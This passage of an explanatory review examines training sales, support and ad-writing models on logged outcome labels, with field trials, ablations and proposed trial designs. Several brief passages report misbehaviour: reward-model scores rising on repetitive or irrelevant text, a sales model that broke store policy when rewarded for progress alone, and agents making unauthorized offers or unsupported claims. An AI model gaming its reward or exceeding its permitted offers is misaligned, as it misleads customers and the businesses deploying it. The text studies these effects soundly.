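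The proposed remedy is to train the model together with a list of hypotheses about why headlines work, such as a curiosity gap. A language model generates the hypotheses from small batches of test results, and a search keeps the set that most improves the generated headlines. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time. These figures measure evaluators' opinions, and clicks might have favored standard fine-tuning. Sudhir (2026) likewise argues in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* for teaching models why content works as well as what works.

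Meta has tried training on past results at a much larger scale. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on about 7 million preference pairs, built from ads that differed only in their text. The model predicted the winner of new pairs only 57% of the time. Even so, in a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, those offered suggestions from the model trained with this reward had a click rate 6.7% higher than those offered suggestions from an imitation model. The rates were about 3.3% and 3.1%, and the 95% interval for the relative gain runs from about 0.7% to 13%.

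The 7 million pairs are more prone to confounding than data from ordinary A/B tests. They came from a tool that tests several texts and directs each ad toward the best performers, so different texts may have reached different people. Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences in click rate to the text, but differences in audience could explain part of them. They also acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. During training, the reward model's scores kept rising after the text had become repetitive or irrelevant, so the researchers used a second reward model and a small number of human judgments to decide when to stop.

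*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) used past A/B tests to decide what to test next. A small model trained on those tests ranked messages, and a language model used the rankings to revise its drafts. In the main trial, 5.1 million people received one of 50 emails, 10 written by people and 40 by AI. The best AI email was opened 45.1% more often than the best human one.

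The ranking was poor. The email it put first finished 43rd of 50, and it ranked the winner 19th. None of its top ten beat the best human email, but its top thirty included five of the six that did. A company that had trained on old tests and deployed the top-ranked email would have done worse than with an average human email.

The comparison is also uneven, because a set of 40 emails is more likely to include an outlier than a set of 10. The trial included no AI emails written without the ranking model, so it can't show how much the old tests contributed. In an offline check with a second, independently trained ranking model, one round of revision improved the drafts and further rounds undid part of the gain. Lee and colleagues measured opens and clicks but not purchases.

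### When a worse reply can do harm

Every randomized trial gives some customers the worse reply, but in ordinary support the harm is often small. For example, a company that handles 100,000 chats a month might try a new reply in 5% of them. If that reply's resolution rate is four percentage points lower, the trial leaves 200 more chats unresolved each month. Adopting the reply everywhere because of a confounded label would leave 4,000 more unresolved each month.

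Adaptive testing sends more traffic to the versions that are doing well, so fewer people get the weaker ones. In a simulation based on their email trial, with 100,000 recipients, Lee and colleagues found that this cut the average loss per email by about two-thirds compared with an even split, while identifying a good email just as reliably. But changing the odds over time can reintroduce confounding. If the leading email gets most of Friday's traffic and people open more emails on Fridays, its overall open rate will be too high. In two smaller trials, the researchers avoided this by using only the first batch, in which every version had an equal share. A company can also compare versions within each batch, or weight the results by the stored odds.

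In crisis counseling, a bad reply could contribute to a death, and few people would accept that risk to get better labels. Randomizing replies there is defensible only when experienced counselors consider the options equally safe and are unsure which would help more. Whether to ask about immediate danger or call emergency services shouldn't be random. Randomizing the replies suggested to counselors suits this setting better than randomizing the replies sent, because a counselor who knows the texter can ignore a suggestion.

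A trial may also be too small to detect rare harm. If a reply caused serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, a trial that used it 5,000 times would have a 61% chance of including no such case. Ratings would not reveal the problem either, since the people harmed are probably among the least likely to leave one. An ethics review, a clinician who reads the alarming transcripts, and a rule for stopping early are therefore necessary even when both replies look harmless. A service that runs no experiments still takes this risk if it trains a model on its logs and deploys it to everyone.

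### Using a small experiment to calibrate a large log

A company that can randomize only a few thousand conversations can still benefit from the millions in its log. One safe way is to train an outcome model on the log and use it to predict results in the experiment, as in DR-CPO. Since the company knows the experiment's randomization probabilities, a bad model can't bias the estimate. If the model explains 30% of the variation in outcomes, the experiment becomes about as precise as one with 43% more conversations (1/0.7 = 1.43).

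Jin and Syrgkanis add a simulator, which runs each candidate model on stored conversations to show what that model would have written. They prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to estimate how users would rate each model. How much precision the log adds depends on the size of the experiment and on how closely the patterns in the log match the ratings the company cares about.

Learning how wrong the log usually is is riskier but potentially more useful. Suppose a company runs experiments on 30 phrases and finds that the log overstates their effects by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 after allowing for noise in the experiments. For another phrase, the estimated gain from the log is 10 points, or 8 after correction, give or take 4. A small experiment on that phrase gives 3 points with a standard error of 3. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared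 error gives 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.4. Including the log makes the estimate slightly more precise, but a much larger log wouldn't help more, because the standard deviation of 4 reflects how much the bias varies between phrases.

As with negative controls, the 30 phrases must resemble the new one in how agents choose when to say them, so the company should pick them at random from the phrases it wants to score.

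Predictions can also guide a new experiment before it has any data. *LOLA* (2024) describes a method for headline tests that treats a language model's prediction as if it were data from earlier visitors, and uses past tests to set how many visitors a prediction counts as. A prediction that counts as 500 visitors strongly influences which headlines the first few hundred real visitors see, but hardly matters after 50,000.

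## Field trials of systems trained on conversation outcomes

A company can also train a model on labels inferred from conversation outcomes without first determining what effect each phrase has, then test with real customers whether the model works better. Two field studies, one in technical support and one in sales, have measured how much such systems help.

### A support assistant trained on top agents' chats

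The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied suggests replies during a chat, and the human agent can send, edit or ignore them. Its model learned from outcome labels and top-performer flags that phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" are associated with good outcomes. Agents may write that mostly when they can already see the solution, as with Tom's "quick fix".

Besides training the assistant on outcome labels, its maker trained it to favor empathy and avoid unprofessional language. The assistant also links to the firm's technical documents.

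The firm that used the assistant sells business software. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer questions from small US companies. Each chat goes to whichever agent is available, so agents who get the assistant don't also get easier customers.

The firm began in August 2020 with a pilot of about 50 agents and gave the assistant to a random half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of who was in the control group, so they compared the 22 treated agents with all colleagues who didn't yet have the assistant. They found gains similar to those in the later rollout. This comparison is weaker than the randomized one because the pilot group may have differed from the rest of the staff.

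The main evidence comes from the rollout over the following autumn and winter. The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom eventually got the assistant. The maker could run only a few training sessions a week, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait, so teammates started using the assistant at different times.

Managers still decided which agents got the assistant first. Agents who later got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. After adjusting only for time and location, the assistant appears to add 0.47 resolved issues an hour, or 24%. Adjusting for each agent's usual performance and experience as well reduces this to 0.30, or 15%, so more than a third of the first estimate came from differences between agents. Methods designed for staggered rollouts gave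 estimates similar to or larger than 15%.

### Faster chats, similar resolution rates

Almost all of the 15% came from speed. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled about 15% more of them per hour. The resolution rate rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Customer satisfaction, measured by how many customers would recommend the agent minus how many wouldn't, hardly changed.

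An assistant trained on outcome-based labels might save agents typing time even if the phrases it learned had no effect on customers. The resolution rate is a better test of whether the phrases help solve problems, and on average it barely changed.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Among the most skilled, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. In the published version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report small gains in speed and small declines in quality for the best and most experienced agents. They suggest the assistant may distract top agents or lead them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

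Confounded labels could produce the same pattern. "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" gives the customer accurate information when an expert writes it after recognizing the fault, but the assistant may suggest it before anyone has done so. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody randomized the suggestions themselves.

Other results suggest that the assistant passed on useful knowledge as well as stock phrases. It shortened chats most on moderately rare topics, by about 14%, compared with about 10% on the two most common topics, payroll and account access. An upbeat phrase should work about equally well on common and rarer topics, but a link to the right document is more useful when the agent doesn't already know the answer. Agents who had used the assistant for some months also stayed faster during software outages, when it suggested nothing, but outages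 were rare and the chats during them may have been unusual.

Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents who initially followed the fewest and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. The agents chose how many suggestions to follow, so this comparison is confounded too. Those who followed more may have had more to gain or been quicker to adapt in general.

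The assistant also changes the data that will train its successor. Top agents followed its suggestions more often over time, and their chats help train later versions. A phrase the model suggested can therefore reappear in the training data as something top performers say, which strengthens its apparent link to good outcomes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of decline during their study. Agents who joined later, and so used a newer version of the model, had first-month gains similar to those of earlier agents.

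### A sales agent trained on matched replies

Tannenbaum reports a much larger trial of Javo, a sales agent that chats with visitors to commercial websites. He founded and runs the company that operates Javo, and he says the study had no independent statistical review, registration or external ethics approval.

Javo began as Qwen3-32B, an open model. The company first trained it to imitate sellers' replies from 4.6 million conversations, only 17.4% of which had an outcome label. The company then used DPO on the 190,000 matched pairs, treating the reply that preceded progress as the preferred one. Progress could be a booking, a lead, or just a customer saying they intended to buy. Customers matched on the transcript can still differ in intent they haven't expressed.

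Another 34,000 examples taught the model limits, such as offering no discount that the site hadn't approved.

From May to September 2026, the trial randomized 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites. Some saw no agent, some were offered Javo, and others were offered an agent based on GPT-5.2, a frontier model since superseded. On 20 sites with staffed chat, another group was offered the site's human associates. Both AI agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools and safety filter. They also had the same basic prompt, but a sales trainer added advice to the GPT-5.2 agent's copy.

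| Javo compared with | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| No agent | Conversion, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| Frontier agent | Conversion, visitors who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
| Frontier agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Human associates | Conversion, visitors who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

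Conversion here means an order, a booking, a paid enrollment or a qualified lead. The comparison with the frontier agent largely avoids selection bias, even though it includes only visitors who chatted, because visitors decided whether to send a first message before either model had written anything. Almost exactly 8.1% of each group sent one.

The comparison with human chat lacks this protection because the chat windows looked different from the start. Only 5.8% of visitors offered human chat used it, so those who did may have differed from those who chatted with Javo. Among visitors who chatted, 11.26% converted with Javo and 11.20% with a human. Average satisfaction ratings were 4.42 out of 5 for Javo and 4.43 for humans. A Javo conversation cost about 6 cents and a human one $3.40.

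Outcome labels can reward pressure as well as good advice, so the trial also tracked harm. Return rates were 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% with no agent, and cancellation rates were 11.9% and 12.2%. Complaints didn't rise either. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of the frontier agent's. They found no unauthorized offers from Javo and three from the frontier agent. These results make it less likely that Javo's gains came from misleading people, though five months is too short to tell whether customers come back.

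### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Tannenbaum tested partly trained versions of Javo on a sales benchmark with a simulated customer, scored from 0 to 10, and on a separate test of whether they followed store policy.

| Version | Selling to a simulated customer | Policy tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.73 | 65% |
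| Imitation only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |
| Full training without the limits | 7.13 | 58% |

Imitation accounts for 0.78 points of the improvement in selling, and the rest of the training for 0.50. Without the examples that taught limits, the model sold slightly better to the simulated customer but followed store policy less well than the untrained base model, so rewarding progress alone may have taught it to break rules.

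The benchmark combines a language model's judgment of the selling with a classifier's estimate of a simulated customer's intent to buy, so it doesn't measure actual purchases. If the simulator or the judge learned from similar conversations, it may have the same false associations as the labels. Tannenbaum cites evidence that two simulators can rank models very differently, with a correlation of only 0.24 between their scores, but his four versions kept the same order with a second simulator.

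He didn't test the partly trained versions on live websites. The trial therefore doesn't show whether preference training sold more than imitation would have.

### Whether the revenue figures fit together

If Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the frontier agent, the frontier agent must have earned less than no agent at all. With $R_J$, $R_F$ and $R_0$ for revenue per visitor with Javo, with the frontier agent and with no agent,

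$$\frac{R_F}{R_0} = \frac{R_J/R_0}{R_J/R_F} = \frac{1.100}{1.169} \approx 0.94$$

The frontier agent apparently lowered revenue by about 6%. This estimate is rough because each published figure is an average over sites. If the errors in the two figures were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −12% to just above zero, so chance could explain much of the drop.

A poor sales agent could put customers off. If the frontier agent did, part of the 16.9% measures how much it hurt sales, and the 10.0% is the better guide for a site that has no agent. The trial randomly assigned some visitors to the frontier agent and others to no agent, so Tannenbaum could have compared the two groups directly, but all of his field comparisons involve Javo.

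The two comparisons with the frontier agent are also hard to reconcile. If the choice of model affects only visitors who chat, and orders are the same size with either agent, revenue per visitor should rise by 21.6% times the chatting visitors' share of revenue. For that rise to be 16.9%, the 8% of visitors who chatted would have to account for 78% of revenue.

Tannenbaum's planning assumptions imply a much smaller share. He assumed that 2.2% of all visitors would convert, that 8% would chat, and that 8% of those who chatted would convert, which gives chatting visitors 29% of conversions. Revenue would then be expected to rise by about 6%, unless orders after a chat with Javo were also about 30% larger. He forecast a rise of 1% to 4% for this comparison.

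Other details are inconsistent too. Under the plan, Javo would count as no worse than human associates if it was at most 10% behind, but the results use a limit of 7%, though Javo passes either way. An appendix refers to a "Registered Plan", although the paper reports no registration. None of this proves that the main result is wrong. But because the seller ran the trial and the reported figures are inconsistent, the trial needs to be replicated before a company relies on its exact numbers.

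### Testing a system and testing its labels

Even a flawless trial of Javo would establish only the effect of the whole system. A visitor offered Javo experiences the combined effects of its base model, imitation training, preference pairs and limits. In the comparison with no agent, the visitor also gets a chat window that wasn't there before. The same is true of the support assistant, which came with document links and a three-hour training session.

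Suppose preference training teaches a model ten new behaviors. Six of them raise conversion by 0.3 percentage points each, three have no effect, and one lowers it by 0.4. If the effects add up, a trial of the model will show a gain of 1.4 points. The company is right to deploy the model, but if it takes the trial as proof that its labels were correct, it will keep the behavior that lowers conversion and use the same labeling method to look for more behaviors.

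Javo proposed a concrete next step, such as adding an item to the cart, in 88% of conversations, compared with 68% for the frontier agent and 78% for human associates. Proposing a next step may help close a sale, but sellers also tend to do it when a customer is about to say yes, so labels based on progress would favor it even if it had no effect. Tannenbaum acknowledges that his analysis of these behaviors doesn't prove what caused the gains.

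A system trained on good labels can still fail in a trial because it responds slowly or gives wrong prices, so a failed trial does not show that the labels were bad.

Another field test shows how little a successful outcome may owe to the conversation. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) describes an AI system that calls users of a commercial app. In two groups of users, its conversion rates were 21.5% and 32.6% higher, in relative terms, than those of a scripted system. In a further test, it achieved about 89% of human callers' conversion rate, but only about 60% of the increase that human callers produced over no contact. Let $c$ be the conversion rate without contact, as a share of the rate with human callers. Then

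$$\frac{0.89 - c}{1 - c} = 0.60, \qquad c \approx 0.73$$

Nearly three-quarters of the conversions after human calls would have happened without any call. A script that labels those calls as successes would credit their wording with many sales the calls did not cause. The company could estimate this share only because it had randomly chosen some users to receive no call.

### Trials that vary the training

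A few studies come closer to testing the training method. Unlike the Javo trial, the Facebook trial by Jiang and colleagues compared training on outcomes with imitation in the field, though it tested single ads instead of conversations. Advertisers with the click-trained model had higher click rates, but they also created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Meta's system favors the versions that perform best, so some of the gain in click rate may have come from having more versions to choose from.

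*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) reports live tests of a support model at two stages of training. The model resolved 11.8% more issues than the existing system after learning to imitate human reasoning and service strategies, and 28.9% more after reinforcement learning. The two results come from different sets of sessions, so the difference between them only roughly indicates how much reinforcement learning added. The rewards measured service capability and safety rather than whether a reply preceded a recorded success.

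Preference training doesn't always improve on supervised training. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a supervised model predicted the correct next action 76.0% of the time. Further training lowered this to 70.0% with DPO and 68.7% with another preference method. This offline test measured a skill that supervised training targets directly, so it may understate how much preference training helps customers. The live tests randomized customers but compared the deployed system with human staff and an older chatbot.

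The closest precedent for testing labels comes from a companion app. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained three reward models on the app's logs. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another predicted whether the user would accept a reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third predicted both. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and sent the one with the highest score. The researchers assigned new users to a chatbot with one of these reward models or to one without a reward model, then followed them for 30 days.

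| What the label recorded | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continued | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User didn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that produced the longest conversations had the lowest user retention of the three. A company that looked only at the outcome it had trained on would have chosen the wrong label. Retention is also a narrow measure, since people may keep using a companion app that isn't good for them.

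Confounding was probably milder here than in human sales calls because a chatbot wrote the logged replies. The reward model also chose among replies to the same user, so a user's general talkativeness didn't favor one reply over another. The trial compared three definitions of success but didn't correct any of the labels for confounding.

### The missing trial

None of these studies randomized customers between a model trained on naive outcome labels and one trained on adjusted labels. Such a trial would start from a single base model and a single set of logs, and change only the labels:

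| Group | Training after imitation |
|---|---|
| Imitation | None |
| Naive labels | Pairs in which the reply with the better outcome wins |
| Adjusted labels | The same pairs, with winners or weights corrected for recorded confounders |
| Random labels | The same pairs, with winners chosen by coin toss |

The correction could use Loghmani's method or any other that fits the company's records. Everything else should stay the same, including the number of training steps, the prompt, the tools and reply speed. The company should measure results outside the chat, for example by counting purchases that customers haven't canceled or returned within a month.

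Comparing naive labels with imitation would show whether outcome-based preference training helps at all. The random labels would show how much of any change comes from the extra training itself, regardless of which responses are labeled as preferred. Comparing adjusted with naive labels would show whether the correction improved the results. Some adjusted labels could still be wrong, and the company would still have to randomize a particular phrase to check its effect.

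Training results vary by chance, as the runs in the Monday test showed. If the company trained only one model on each set of labels, it might mistake a lucky run for a better method. It could instead train five models per group and divide each group's customers among them.

A large company could get enough customers for such a trial. If 10% of conversations end in a sale with a system trained on naive labels and 10.5% with one trained on adjusted labels, the trial needs about 58,000 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, plus some more for variation between training runs. In the Javo trial, 452,000 visitors chatted with Javo alone.

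A company could run the trial with far fewer conversations by including only those in which the naive and adjusted models would behave differently. Suppose this happens in one conversation in ten, and the adjusted model raises the sales rate in those from 10% to 15%. Across all conversations, the gain is only half a percentage point, which would take 116,000 conversations to detect. But the company could have both models draft each reply and randomize the customer at the first turn where the drafts differ in substance. The trial would then need about 700 such conversations per group, which the company could find among roughly 14,000.
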